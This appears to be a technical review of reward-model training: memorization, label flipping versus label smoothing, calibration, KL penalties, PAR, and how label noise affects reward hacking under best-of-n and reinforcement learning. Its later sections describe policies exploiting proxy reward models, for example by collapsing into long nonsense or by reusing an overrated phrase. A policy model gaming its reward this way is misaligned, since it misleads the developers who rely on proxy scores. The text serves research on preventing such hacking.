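Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured memorization by training 25 reward models on different subsets of each of two human preference datasets, PRISM (57,900 pairs) and Community (137,000 pairs). For any given pair, 20 of the models trained on it and 5 did not. The pair's memorization score is the average probability that the 20 models that trained on it give to the person's choice, minus the average probability from the 5 that did not. Each reward model was a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, fine-tuned through adapters that hold about 2% of its parameters.

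Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes to study memorization, although validation accuracy peaked after the first. Accuracy then fell from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. The training loss dropped sharply after each pass, which they took as a sign of memorization.

Many of the memorized pairs were easy. The models were more confident on training pairs where people had a stronger preference, but preference strength barely affected their confidence on held-out pairs. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that widening the gap on a pair the model already gets right is a safe way to lower the Bradley–Terry loss. The PRISM loss included the person's own margin, which may explain part of the pattern there, but the pattern also appeared on Community, where the researchers had to estimate margins from other users' choices. Smoothing or fresh flips would cap the gap and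 so remove most of this incentive.

The models also memorized exceptions to the general patterns they had learned. On unseen pairs, they favored longer responses and responses that complied with the request. When people had preferred a short answer or a refusal, the models tended to get the pair right only if it was in their training data. A model that memorizes these exceptions can lower its training loss and still reward length everywhere else, which a policy could exploit. Verhoeven and colleagues did not optimize a policy to test this.

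Whether reward models memorize mislabelled pairs remains open. The study flipped no labels and did not identify which existing labels were wrong. Its nearest substitute is pairs on which users disagree, such as those about political topics. Models tended to give these pairs middling probabilities whether or not they had trained on them. Random flips differ because reversing a pair in which the longer response won creates an apparent exception to the length rule, and the models memorized exceptions of that sort. The scores are also noisy, with only five held-out models per pair, and the features the researchers examined explained less than 40% of the variation in them. A smaller repeat with a 3-billion-parameter model gave closely correlated results.

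### DisturbLabel, where flipping was the remedy

The use of deliberate label flipping as a regularizer comes from image classification. Each time a training image came up, *DisturbLabel* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2016) replaced its label, with probability α, with one drawn uniformly from all the classes. The draw can return the true label, so with two classes an α of 20% gives a flip rate of 10%.

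Using a small network without data augmentation, they found these test errors:

| Dataset | No regularization | DisturbLabel | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.68% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 22.50% | 20.26% | 19.42% |

DisturbLabel helped most when data were scarce. With 600 MNIST images instead of 60,000, it cut the error from 10.92% to 6.38%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, the error fell only from 43.1% to 42.8%. In that run, Xie and colleagues had also weakened dropout, an older method that switches off random units during training.

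Xie and colleagues also trained on soft labels equal to the average of the random ones. These gave nearly the same accuracy as ordinary training, so in this experiment the benefit came from the randomness. This result casts some doubt on label smoothing, which *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (2015) introduced as an estimate of the average effect of dropping labels at random. Xie and colleagues suggest that randomness helps because each step uses a different noisy version of the dataset, so training resembles averaging many networks that share weights. But the comparison used only one small network and two easy datasets.

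### The hidden penalty in fresh noise

Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019) give a more precise explanation in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*. They add fresh random noise to the labels at every step and train with squared loss. When the network already fits its clean labels exactly, the clean gradient is zero, but each noisy label still moves the parameters, and moves them more where the output is more sensitive to them. These movements cancel on average but keep the parameters jittering around the minimum.

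This jitter has a lasting effect, which is easiest to see with one parameter θ. Let L(θ) be the clean loss, η the learning rate, σ² the variance of the label noise and B the batch size. The jitter settles at a variance of about λ/2, where λ = ησ²/B. (Curvature cancels out, because it strengthens both the pushes and the pull back to the minimum.) Averaged over the jitter, the slope of the loss is

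L′(θ) + (λ/4) L‴(θ),

which is the slope of L + (λ/4) L″. Training therefore proceeds as if the loss included a penalty on its own curvature, and the parameters drift slowly through the set of perfect fits towards flatter ones. With many parameters, L″ becomes the sum of the curvatures in all directions. At a perfect fit this sum equals the squared length of the output's gradient, averaged over the training examples. A flat minimum is thus one where small changes to the weights hardly alter the predictions.

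Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extend the result to larger learning rates and longer stretches of training, and to classification with random flips. (They call the flipping algorithm "SGD with Label Smoothing", though it does sample the flips.) Applied to a reward model, where the output on a pair is the reward gap g, their formula for small learning rates gives a penalty of

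[ηε(1 − ε)/(4B)] × the average of ‖∇g‖² over the training pairs,

where ∇g is the gradient of the gap with respect to the weights. The penalty discourages scores that depend delicately on the weights. But the average covers only training pairs, so it doesn't directly restrain the score of an out-of-distribution response, which is where a policy finds most of its exploits.

Smoothing doesn't produce this penalty. When every reward gap equals its smoothed target, the gradient on each pair is exactly zero, so the weights stop changing. The same happens once a model has fully memorized fixed flips. Fixed data can keep the weights jittering only if they contain contradictions that no model can fit. Blanc and colleagues note that fresh noise is equivalent to ordinary training on two copies of each example, one with its label raised slightly and one with it lowered slightly. A preference dataset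 in which several people judged the same pairs and disagreed should have a similar effect without any added flips.

Experiments on images support the theory. Damian and colleagues started from networks that fitted CIFAR-10 perfectly but scored only 76% or 48% on test images. Fresh flips at a rate of 20% moved both to flatter solutions and raised their accuracy to the level of ordinary training in the first case and to within a point of it in the second. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), fresh noise did beat ordinary training, by about 1.5 points over 160 passes, though without the usual momentum or weight decay.

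Huang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, come closest to the reward-modeling loss by using the logistic loss. Each input has a patch with a weak class pattern and a background patch. Plain gradient descent memorizes the backgrounds and ends with a test error of at least 24%. When labels are flipped afresh at every step, memorization stays bounded while the model keeps learning the class pattern, which all the examples share, and the test error falls towards zero. Huang, Han and colleagues note that smoothing matches flipping on average but may follow a different path in training. Their theorem compares flipping only with plain gradient descent, so smoothing might also have helped.

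### How far does a fine-tuned reward model meet the conditions?

The proof by Damian and colleagues assumes a smooth network, a constant learning rate that is not too large, and a starting point where the training loss is already close to its minimum. A constant rate is realistic, since Verhoeven and colleagues used one after a short warm-up. The starting point is unrealistic because a reward model is still far from fitting every label after one pass over human preferences. Developers have reason to stop after one pass, since extra passes did not raise the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

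Most of the theory concerns plain stochastic gradient descent, but developers usually train reward models with AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight. Li, Wen and Lyu (2025) show in *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* that Adam, a close relative of AdamW, also drifts towards flatter solutions under label noise. However, it reduces a different measure of sharpness, the sum of the square roots of the curvatures along each weight. In one toy problem, this let Adam recover sparse solutions from less data than plain gradient descent needed, but it brought no advantage in another.

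The largest obstacle is that the drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps, where η is the learning rate. At 10⁻⁵, a common rate in fine-tuning, that would be ten billion steps, although this figure is rough because the theory leaves the constant open. One pass over 100,000 pairs in batches of 64 takes about 1,600 steps. The penalty is also proportional to the learning rate. Under plain gradient descent with the same batch size and flip rate, it would be 10,000 times weaker at 10⁻⁵ than at the rate of 0.1 that Zhang and colleagues used. Fresh flips are therefore unlikely to flatten a reward model much in an ordinary training run.

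### Which benefits need actual randomness?

| | Fixed flips | Fresh flips | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the data | Same as fresh flips | Same as fixed flips | Same average loss, less variance |
| Wrong labels to memorize after many passes | Yes | Very few | None added |
| Cap on the gap if the model memorizes pairs | Lost | Kept | Kept |
| Penalty on curvature near a perfect fit | Fades as the model fits the labels | Persists | None |

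Smoothing therefore provides the cap, and so protects against overconfidence, without adding wrong labels. The curvature penalty depends on randomly sampling the flips, and results from Xie and colleagues suggest that DisturbLabel's accuracy gain does too. Both effects appeared in image networks trained for many passes. For a reward model trained in a single pass, sampling the flips mostly adds variance, so smoothing is the better way to get the same average loss.

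No published study appears to have trained reward models on labels flipped afresh at every step and then optimized a policy against them. The nearest evidence comes from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), where best-of-n sampling exploited proxy reward models more when their training labels contained added noise. That experiment did not compare fixed flips with fresh ones.

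## Does a less confident, better calibrated reward model resist optimization?

Label flipping and label smoothing both keep a reward model from outputting extreme probabilities, which usually improves its calibration. Lower confidence and better calibration do not by themselves make the model harder to exploit with best-of-n sampling. The same is mostly true for reinforcement learning, although a bounded reward can change the course of training.

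### Measuring calibration on preference pairs

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by stated probability. In each bin they compare the average stated probability, conf, with the share of predictions that came true, acc:

ECE = Σ (nₘ/n) · |accₘ − confₘ|,

where nₘ of the n predictions fall in bin m. Suppose a reward model states 90% on half of its pairs and is right on 75% of them, and states 60% on the other half and is right on 60%. Its ECE is 0.075.

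Datasets store the preferred response first, which distorts calibration measurements on preference pairs. Shen and colleagues point out that any probability above 50% for the stored winner is correct by definition. A bin around 70% would then show 100% accuracy, and only a perfect model with probabilities of 0 and 1 could reach an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. They therefore enter each pair twice, once in each order, and count how often the first response wins.

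A model can have a low ECE without being able to tell which response is better. A model that gives every pair 50% has an ECE of zero, since the first response wins in exactly half of the entries. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) therefore reports ECE but relies on measures such as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The 50% model has a Brier score of 0.25, while a perfect model scores zero. The Bradley–Terry loss on held-out pairs is another such measure.

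### Flips lower the calibration error and the accuracy

Shen and colleagues made the clearest early measurement. They trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four preference datasets: HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback (whose rankings come from an AI model), LMSYS (users' votes on chatbot answers) and SafeRLHF. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept this share of their peak accuracy:

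| Training data | OPT (350M) | TinyLlama (1B) | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 2 Chat (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| LMSYS | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |

They conclude that label flips don't affect performance until the rate reaches 30–40%. That seems too generous, because guessing already scores 50%. A reward model that kept 95% of a 75% peak accuracy would score 71%, a modest loss, but one that kept 79% of a 65% peak would score 51%, barely better than guessing. The 7B base model also kept a smaller share of its peak accuracy than either smaller model on every dataset. It may have memorized more of the flipped labels, or it may have had more accuracy to lose.

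Calibration improved, however. On RewardBench, a standard test set of preference pairs, the ECE of the Llama 2 Chat model trained on UltraFeedback fell from 0.183 with no flips to 0.086 with 30% flips. This is probably because two errors partly cancelled. The original model was overconfident, and flips drew its probabilities towards 0.5. At a flip rate of 30%, a model that fitted its flipped labels perfectly would never give a response more than a 70% chance of winning, so it would be underconfident on clean labels. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels carry no information and the model gives a probability of about 0.5 on every pair, which makes it the unskilled model with a perfect ECE.

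More recent results show a similar loss of accuracy. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on preferences graded from −3 (the first response is significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better), and tested the effect of replacing some grades with random ones. Average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random grades and to 0.757 with 50%.

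These percentages overstate the flip rate, because a random grade reverses a preference only three times in seven and produces a tie one time in seven. If a tie counts as half a flip, 25% and 50% random grades correspond to flip rates of 12.5% and 25%. At the higher rate the model kept 90% of its accuracy, in line with most of Shen and colleagues' table. The smaller drop at the lower rate is hard to tell from chance. When Afsharrad and colleagues instead moved grades up or down by a single step, accuracy varied between 0.808 and 0.846 with no trend, and was highest when they moved every grade. On RM-Bench, a second benchmark, accuracy was 0.654 with clean grades, 0.655 with 25% random grades and 0.629 with 50%.

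*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) found that well-calibrated reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard also tend to be accurate, though the correlation was imperfect. A low ECE is not a sign of quality when label noise produced it, because the noise also lowers accuracy.

### Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores

Best-of-n selects the highest-scoring response, so applying an increasing function to the scores, such as halving them or taking the logistic function, does not change its choice. This holds even if the function differs from prompt to prompt. A developer can therefore improve or worsen a reward model's calibration without changing which responses best-of-n selects.

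Gao and colleagues relied on this fact when they corrected their proxies, which noise-free labels had left miscalibrated. After the experiments, they rescaled each proxy's scores to fit a validation set of soft labels, and noted that the correction "does not affect BoN at all". It moves the proxy curve on the plot but not the gold curve. They thought the scale probably made no difference to their reinforcement learning runs either, because those runs had no KL penalty and the Adam optimizer cancels the scale of the loss.

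An experiment with coding agents shows how far calibration and best-of-n performance can come apart. Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained reward models to judge whether an agent's attempt had fixed a software issue, without running any tests. They held the amount of training data fixed and varied the ratio of successful to failed attempts. In principle this mostly adds a constant to every log-odds, which spoils calibration and preserves order. They then used each reward model to pick one of 32 attempts:

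| Successes to failures in training | ECE, smaller agent | Issues resolved | ECE, larger agent | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 62.0% | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 60.8% | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 61.6% | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 60.2% | 0.541 | 70.6% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) more than quadrupled from the first row to the last, but the share of resolved issues fell by less than two percentage points. With the larger agent, the best result came from a reward model with an ECE of 0.299.

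The same reasoning casts doubt on some measures of how severe a reward model's mistakes are. Afsharrad and colleagues compared their graded model with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model on the pairs each ranked wrongly. The graded model made 282 errors, with an average gap of 0.50 in the wrong direction, while the ordinary model made 433, with an average gap of 3.83. They describe the smaller gap as an 87% reduction in severity that matters for reinforcement learning. Making fewer errors is a real improvement, but the two models score on different scales, and the graded model's training includes a penalty that keeps its scale small. Dividing all of the ordinary model's scores by 7.6 would shrink its average gap just as much without correcting any of its 433 errors.

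Label noise can therefore affect best-of-n only by changing which response scores highest. Label flips don't systematically improve the ranking, and they can make it worse through sampling error or conflicts between indirect comparisons.

### Smaller rewards act like a stronger KL penalty

Reinforcement learning does use the size of the rewards. With the KL penalty from Ziegler and colleagues' objective, the best possible policy is

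π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp[r(x, y)/β_KL].

The optimal policy depends on the reward r and the KL penalty weight β_KL only through the ratio r/β_KL, so multiplying every reward by c has the same effect as dividing β_KL by c. For example, halving all the rewards at a penalty weight of 0.1 gives the same policy as keeping the original rewards and raising the weight to 0.2. Flipping 10% of the labels multiplies small reward gaps by about 0.8, which is like raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.125.

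A stronger KL penalty is a weak defence, at least in the one careful test of it. Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a reward model of 1.2 billion parameters each, and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL. A stronger penalty made the gold reward level off sooner, much as stopping the run early would. It also raised the proxy reward at a given KL, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

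If that holds generally, a policy trained on a uniformly shrunken reward follows the same curve but stops earlier. A developer who compares two reward models at the same KL penalty weight, β_KL, will then see less hacking with the shrunken one, and may credit the label noise for robustness that a larger β_KL would also have provided.

Harmful label noise can look helpful when the runs being compared stop at different KL distances. This can be illustrated with invented numbers in Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, R(d) = d(α − β log d) with d = √KL. If clean labels give α = 1 and β = 0.5, and noisy labels lower α to 0.9, a clean run that goes too far, to a KL of 36 nats, ends with a gold reward of 0.62. A noisy run that has smaller rewards and stops at 9 nats ends with 1.05. But at 9 nats the clean run would have had a gold reward of 1.35, and its peak is also higher,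 at 1.36 against 1.11. The harm from the noise is visible only when the runs are compared at matched KL, preferably along the whole curve.

Comparing two runs after the same number of steps doesn't solve the problem. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a policy learns slowly when its reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy tends to produce, however accurate those scores are. Experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support this result. Noise that narrows the reward gaps can therefore leave the policy closer to its starting point when the run ends. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) makes the more general point that reducing optimization pressure does not fix an unreliable reward.

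Some algorithms remove the scale altogether. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, then subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, write out the short proof that replacing r with ar + b, for any positive a, leaves the result unchanged:

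[(ar + b) − (aμ + b)]/(as) = (r − μ)/s,

where μ and s are the group's mean and standard deviation. With GRPO, a uniform shrinkage of the rewards doesn't even buy the effect of an earlier stop. The division can also magnify errors, because when a group of responses nearly ties, it stretches whatever small differences separate them, including the accidental ones.

Label flips do more than rescale rewards. They shrink large reward gaps proportionally more than small ones, and no single value of β_KL can reproduce that. Comparing the two policies at the same KL removes most of the confusion between scale and robustness, but the policies can still favour different responses.

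### Does better calibration help reinforcement learning?

The strongest evidence that a less confident, better calibrated reward model resists optimization comes from Shum and colleagues. Two of their early reward models looked equally good at picking the best of many attempts, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When they were used as rewards for reinforcement learning, the agent improved smoothly with the first model, but training became unstable and collapsed with the second. The first model's calibration error was a third of the second's.

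A larger comparison gave a similar result. An agent trained on a poorly calibrated reward model resolved 12.0% of the recent software issues in SWE-Bench Live, compared with 20.4% for an agent trained on the final reward model. On Terminal Bench, which tests command-line work, the agents scored 15.0% and 31.3%, respectively.

The models in both comparisons differed in AUC as well as calibration, and Shum and colleagues call both properties critical. (AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen success outscores a randomly chosen failure.) The failing model's AUC was 0.095 lower in the first comparison, and the poorly calibrated model in the larger comparison also had a lower AUC. Best-of-n tests only whether the top response is good, whereas reinforcement learning also learns from the order of the others. The collapse could therefore come entirely from bad ordering below the top response,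 which recalibration would not repair.

Agnihotri and Kapoor came closer to isolating the effect of calibration. They built two judges of mathematical answers on the same 27-billion-parameter model, with the same prompt and calibration procedure. One judge's probability comes from a specially trained output layer, and the other's comes from the model's ordinary next-word probabilities. They used each judge to train a 1.7-billion-parameter policy for 100 steps with a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the size of the reward still affected training.

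On 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the first judge had an expected calibration error of 0.074 and the second 0.141. The first judge also ranked answers slightly better, with an AUC of 0.956 against 0.943. The policies trained with them scored 76.8% and 75.5% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, up from 72.2% before training. The 1.3-point difference has a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 3.1, and evaluating one checkpoint twice changed its score by about a point. Roughly halving the calibration error therefore brought no clear gain in accuracy, even with slightly better ranking.

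The experiment tested learning more than exploitation. On average, both judges scored the answers below their true accuracy throughout training, so there was little sign of inflated scores being exploited. A longer run might have shown a difference between the judges.

### Bounded rewards can change how training goes

The rescaling argument covers only linear changes. Passing rewards through an increasing function that flattens out, such as the logistic function, also preserves their order, so it doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. But it does change which improvements reinforcement learning rewards most. Suppose a policy could raise one response's reward from 5 to 10 or another's from −2 to 3. Either change adds 5 to the raw reward. After the logistic function, the first adds 0.007 and the second adds 0.83, so the policy gains far more from improving weak responses than from raising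 scores that are already high.

Fu and colleagues built a method called Preference As Reward (PAR) on this idea. For each prompt they sample one or more reference responses from the starting policy, and reward a new response y with

r_RL = the average of σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y_ref)) over the references.

This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the new response beats a reference. It lies between 0 and 1 and is steepest when the two responses score the same, which is roughly where training starts. Fu and colleagues wanted both properties because the bound keeps very large rewards out of training, and the early steepness lets the policy learn quickly while its scores are low and, in their experience, safer to optimize.

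They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model with PPO on about 33,000 UltraFeedback prompts, using a reward model with roughly 70% accuracy. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V3, compared the results with the starting policy and adjusted for length. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general instructions, at the end of one pass and at the checkpoint that had done best on a separate test set:

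| Reward used in training | End of one pass | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 70.5% |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 70.6% |
| Log of the logistic function (no lower bound) | 47.6% | 72.2% |
| One reward model with the averaged weights of five | 60.7% | 70.0% |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| PAR | 70.8% | 69.4% |

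By the end of training, the policy trained on raw scores had collapsed into long, ornate nonsense, while the one trained with PAR still beat its starting point 70.8% of the time. PAR also held up over a second pass, when its two nearest competitors declined. But the best checkpoints were all about equally good, and Fu and colleagues say that PAR does not improve peak performance. They present its benefit as a wider window in which to stop training. The raw reward model was no more exploitable than the bounded one when measured by peak gold reward.

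Much of this benefit may still come from the scale of the reward. Rescaling by the running minimum and maximum is a linear change at any given moment, and it gave most of PAR's improvement over one pass. It compresses the range of scores to a width of 1, which gives a fixed KL penalty more weight relative to the reward. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the penalty weight on raw scores from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Several of the failing methods broke down once the proxy reward passed about 6, a level that PAR and the minimum–maximum method never reached. These results are consistent with the policy avoiding over-optimization by moving less from its starting point. The checkpoints in the table were selected by training time or win rate, so the table can't show whether PAR does better at the same KL.

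Bounding rewards between 0 and 1 hardly restrains the policy in the long run. With the penalty weight of 0.005 that Fu and colleagues used, the optimal policy can still multiply the odds of one response over another by as much as e^200. PAR must therefore work mainly by slowing the policy's progress during training as scores rise. Fu and colleagues accept that enough training would bring back reward hacking.

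Part of the collapse may have come from the optimizer rather than from exploitation of the reward model. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to predict how much reward a response will earn, and very large rewards make that prediction unstable. PAR kept the critic's loss much steadier. When Fu and colleagues switched to GRPO, which has no critic, they saw no reward hacking with either raw scores or PAR, and PAR was only slightly better late in training.

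Their theory adds less than the experiments. One theorem bounds the variance of the total reward by 1/(1 − γ)², where γ discounts later rewards, but the PPO runs used γ = 1, which makes the bound infinite. The other theorem shows that policy updates are less noisy when the reward is the probability σ(r − r_ref) than when it is randomly set to 1 with that probability and 0 otherwise. It doesn't show that the squashed reward is better than the raw one. Label flipping differs from label smoothing in the same way, because random sampling adds variance without changing the average.

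PAR works on a trained reward model, so it needs no altered labels. It preserves the order of every set of responses to a prompt and bounds the reward of any response the policy can write. Flipped labels limit the reward gap only on pairs that annotators compare directly, and they reduce accuracy. A developer who wants milder rewards can get them with less loss of accuracy by squashing the scores or raising the KL penalty after the reward model is trained than by flipping labels.

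## With limited data, does flipping labels make reward hacking worse?

Flipping labels probably makes reward hacking worse when data are limited. Random flips leave a reward model with less information about which responses are better, so its scores contain larger errors, and optimization favors responses whose scores are too high. In an experiment that varied both label flipping and the amount of data, hacking was more pronounced with flips, though gold reward later recovered in some of those runs.

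### How much is a flipped label worth?

Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about an unknown quantity. Twice the information halves the variance of the best estimate. For a pair with true reward gap Δ, a clean label carries p(1 − p) units of information about Δ, where p = σ(Δ). If a developer flips labels at rate ε, the better response wins with probability q = ε + (1 − 2ε)p, and the information in each label falls to this fraction of its clean value:

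(1 − 2ε)² · p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)].

Near a tie, p and q are both one half, so the fraction is simply (1 − 2ε)². At a flip rate of 25% that is a quarter, and 10,000 flipped labels reveal as much as 2,500 clean ones. Labels on wider gaps lose more:

| True gap | Worth at ε = 0.05 | Worth at ε = 0.1 | Worth at ε = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
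| 4 | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

This is because the reward model learns how wide a gap is from how often the worse response wins. At a gap of 4, the worse response wins only 1.8% of clean comparisons. With 25% of labels flipped, it wins 26% of the time, and nearly all of those wins come from the flips.

Learning which response is better also takes more labels. At a gap of 2, a single clean label identifies the better response 88% of the time. With 25% of labels flipped, matching that accuracy takes a majority vote of nine labels.

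These figures already assume that the developer knows the flip rate and corrects for it. The noise-aware and unbiased losses can correct the average effect of the flips, but they can't recover the lost information.

Label smoothing doesn't have this drawback. A target of 0.75 still shows which response won, so the smoothed label contains all the information in the original. Flipping labels at the corresponding rate ε produces the same average target but adds ε(1 − ε) to its variance, which is 0.09 at a rate of 10% and 0.19 at 25%. If one response in a pair always wins, the smoothed targets are all identical, while any variation under flipping is noise the developer added.

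### Deliberate flips compound existing errors

Human labels already contain mistakes. If a share e of them are wrong at random and a developer flips a further share ε, the combined error rate is

e + ε − 2eε.

The last term appears because some flips correct labels that were already wrong. With 25% existing errors and 10% deliberate flips, the total error rate is 30%.

Randomly flipping 10% of labels in a dataset with a 25% error rate raises the error rate to 30%, which substantially increases the amount of data needed. Near a tie, a label with a 25% error rate is worth 0.25 of a clean label, so matching one clean label takes 4 labels. At a 30% error rate, each label is worth 0.16 of a clean one, and matching it takes 6.25. The same flips on perfectly clean data would raise the requirement from 1 label to about 1.56. Deliberate noise therefore requires four times as many extra comparisons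 on the dataset that already had errors.

A developer usually can't tell which of these situations applies. The automatic check in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* flagged 1.44% of labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 6.09% in UltraFeedback and 47.77% in SHP, a dataset of human preferences. Real mistakes cluster on close pairs, so a formula that assumes uniform errors is only approximate. But it is clear enough that the noisier the data already are, the more new comparisons it takes to make up for each deliberate flip.

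### Optimization selects the favorable errors

Under best-of-n, a response can be selected because it is good or because the reward model scores it too high. Larger errors would matter less if the policy produced responses at random, because overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel.

Suppose gold rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy adds an independent normal error with variance v. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24. Among 1,000 responses, the one with the highest proxy score therefore has an expected proxy reward of 3.24 · √(1 + v) and an expected gold reward of 3.24/√(1 + v).

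| Error variance | Proxy reward of the winner | Gold reward of the winner | Error in its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 2.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Flipping 25% of labels could plausibly cause an increase of this size. If the proxy's errors come entirely from having too few comparisons, and most pairs are close in reward, each label carries a quarter as much information, so the error variance quadruples.

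With the noisier reward model, the selected response is worse but has a higher proxy score, so a developer who watched only the proxy would think the result had improved. Half of that score is error, compared with a fifth under the cleaner reward model. More sampling can recover the lost gold reward in this example, but it takes about 28,000 samples to match what the cleaner model reached with 1,000.

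### When does gold reward actually fall?

As Gao and colleagues noted, independent, normally distributed error slows the rise in gold reward but never reverses it. Gold reward falls only if the errors have heavier tails or systematically favor bad responses.

With heavy tails, very large errors are rare but far more common than a normal distribution would allow. Take the example with an error variance of 0.25, and suppose that one response in a thousand also receives 8 extra points for no good reason. Expected gold reward under best-of-n is then:

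| Samples | Gold reward |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 2.03 |
| 1,000 | 1.22 |
| 3,000 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 1.35 |

With 100 samples, a response with the bonus appears only about a tenth of the time. With 3,000, one nearly always appears, and it scores highest whatever its quality. With 10,000, about ten responses have the same bonus, so the rest of the score decides which of them is chosen, and gold reward rises again.

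Errors unrelated to quality can cancel the gains from optimization, but they can't make the selected responses worse on average than random ones. That requires a proxy that gives its highest scores to bad responses. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* constructs such a case with 60,000 summaries of one Reddit post. In its mildest version, the proxy equals the true reward except among the top 5% of summaries, where it ranks better ones lower. Best-of-n reaches that region quickly, since 50 samples include at least one of those summaries more than 90% of the time. From about 50 samples on, a softer selection rule gave roughly 10% more true reward than taking the highest-scoring summary.

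Random flips favor no particular kind of response, but they can still cause systematic errors because a reward model scores responses by features that many responses share. Consider a phrase that makes a response 3 points worse and appears in just four training pairs, each time in only one of the two responses. With clean labels, the chance that responses with the phrase win at least three of the four comparisons is about 1 in 2,400. With 25% of labels flipped, it is about 1 in 15. Among a thousand such phrases, probably none would win that often with clean labels, but about 65 would with flipped labels. A policy that finds one of those 65 can use it in every answer.

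More data mostly solves this. If each phrase appears in 40 pairs, fewer than one in a thousand would win a majority, even with 25% of labels flipped. Flips should therefore mainly harm what the model learns about features that are rare in the training data, and a smaller dataset has more of those. These numbers are only illustrative because real reward models pool evidence across similar phrases.

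### A direct test with 25% flips

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* also tests proxies trained on flipped labels, using the gold-and-proxy design. The gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. The researchers used its scores to label datasets of 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 and 80,000 pairs, and made two versions of each, one with clean labels and one with 25% of the labels flipped at random. They trained 44-million-parameter proxies on every version with four random seeds. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts, which allows best-of-n up to a KL of about 8.4 nats.

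Some proxies led to reward hacking even with clean labels, but the hacking was more pronounced with flipped labels and more apparent with smaller datasets. Both results fit the argument about lost information, since flipped labels and small datasets each give the reward model less to learn from.

The effect of dataset size is hard to judge because the researchers use "reward hacking" only for gold reward that rises and then falls, and treat an immediate decline as a separate pattern. Some proxies did produce an immediate decline, so choosing a response at random would have been better than using those reward models at all. The researchers suggest that errors may surface earlier with larger datasets, making gold reward fall from the start, while a proxy trained on less data can show a misleading early gain. A dataset that seems to cause less hacking by this definition could therefore still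 lead to a worse outcome.

The noisy runs also had exceptions. In some runs with 25% flips and either 20,000 or 80,000 pairs, gold reward fell or stayed flat over small and medium numbers of samples, then rose sharply at large ones. The researchers call this "reward grokking" and leave its cause to future work. The example with the 8-point bonus suggests one possible cause. Once several overrated responses appear in every batch, the proxy may again pick the better ones among them, but nobody has checked whether this happened.

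That example also raises a problem for the researchers' theorem that, under best-of-n, the gold reward curve turns at most once for any bounded gold reward. In the example the curve turns twice, and clipping the rewards to make them bounded would barely change the figures. The theorem seems to need a further condition, such as average gold reward turning at most once as the proxy score rises. This matters in practice because the researchers' method for choosing n looks for a single turning point.

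The noisy proxies were still useful at low optimization pressure. Soft best-of-n applies less pressure than ordinary best-of-n by picking response i with probability proportional to exp(λrᵢ), where rᵢ is its proxy reward and a smaller λ makes the choice more random. With a well-chosen λ, its gold reward reached the same peak as ordinary best-of-n's and then stayed nearly level instead of falling. But choosing λ this way requires some gold scores.

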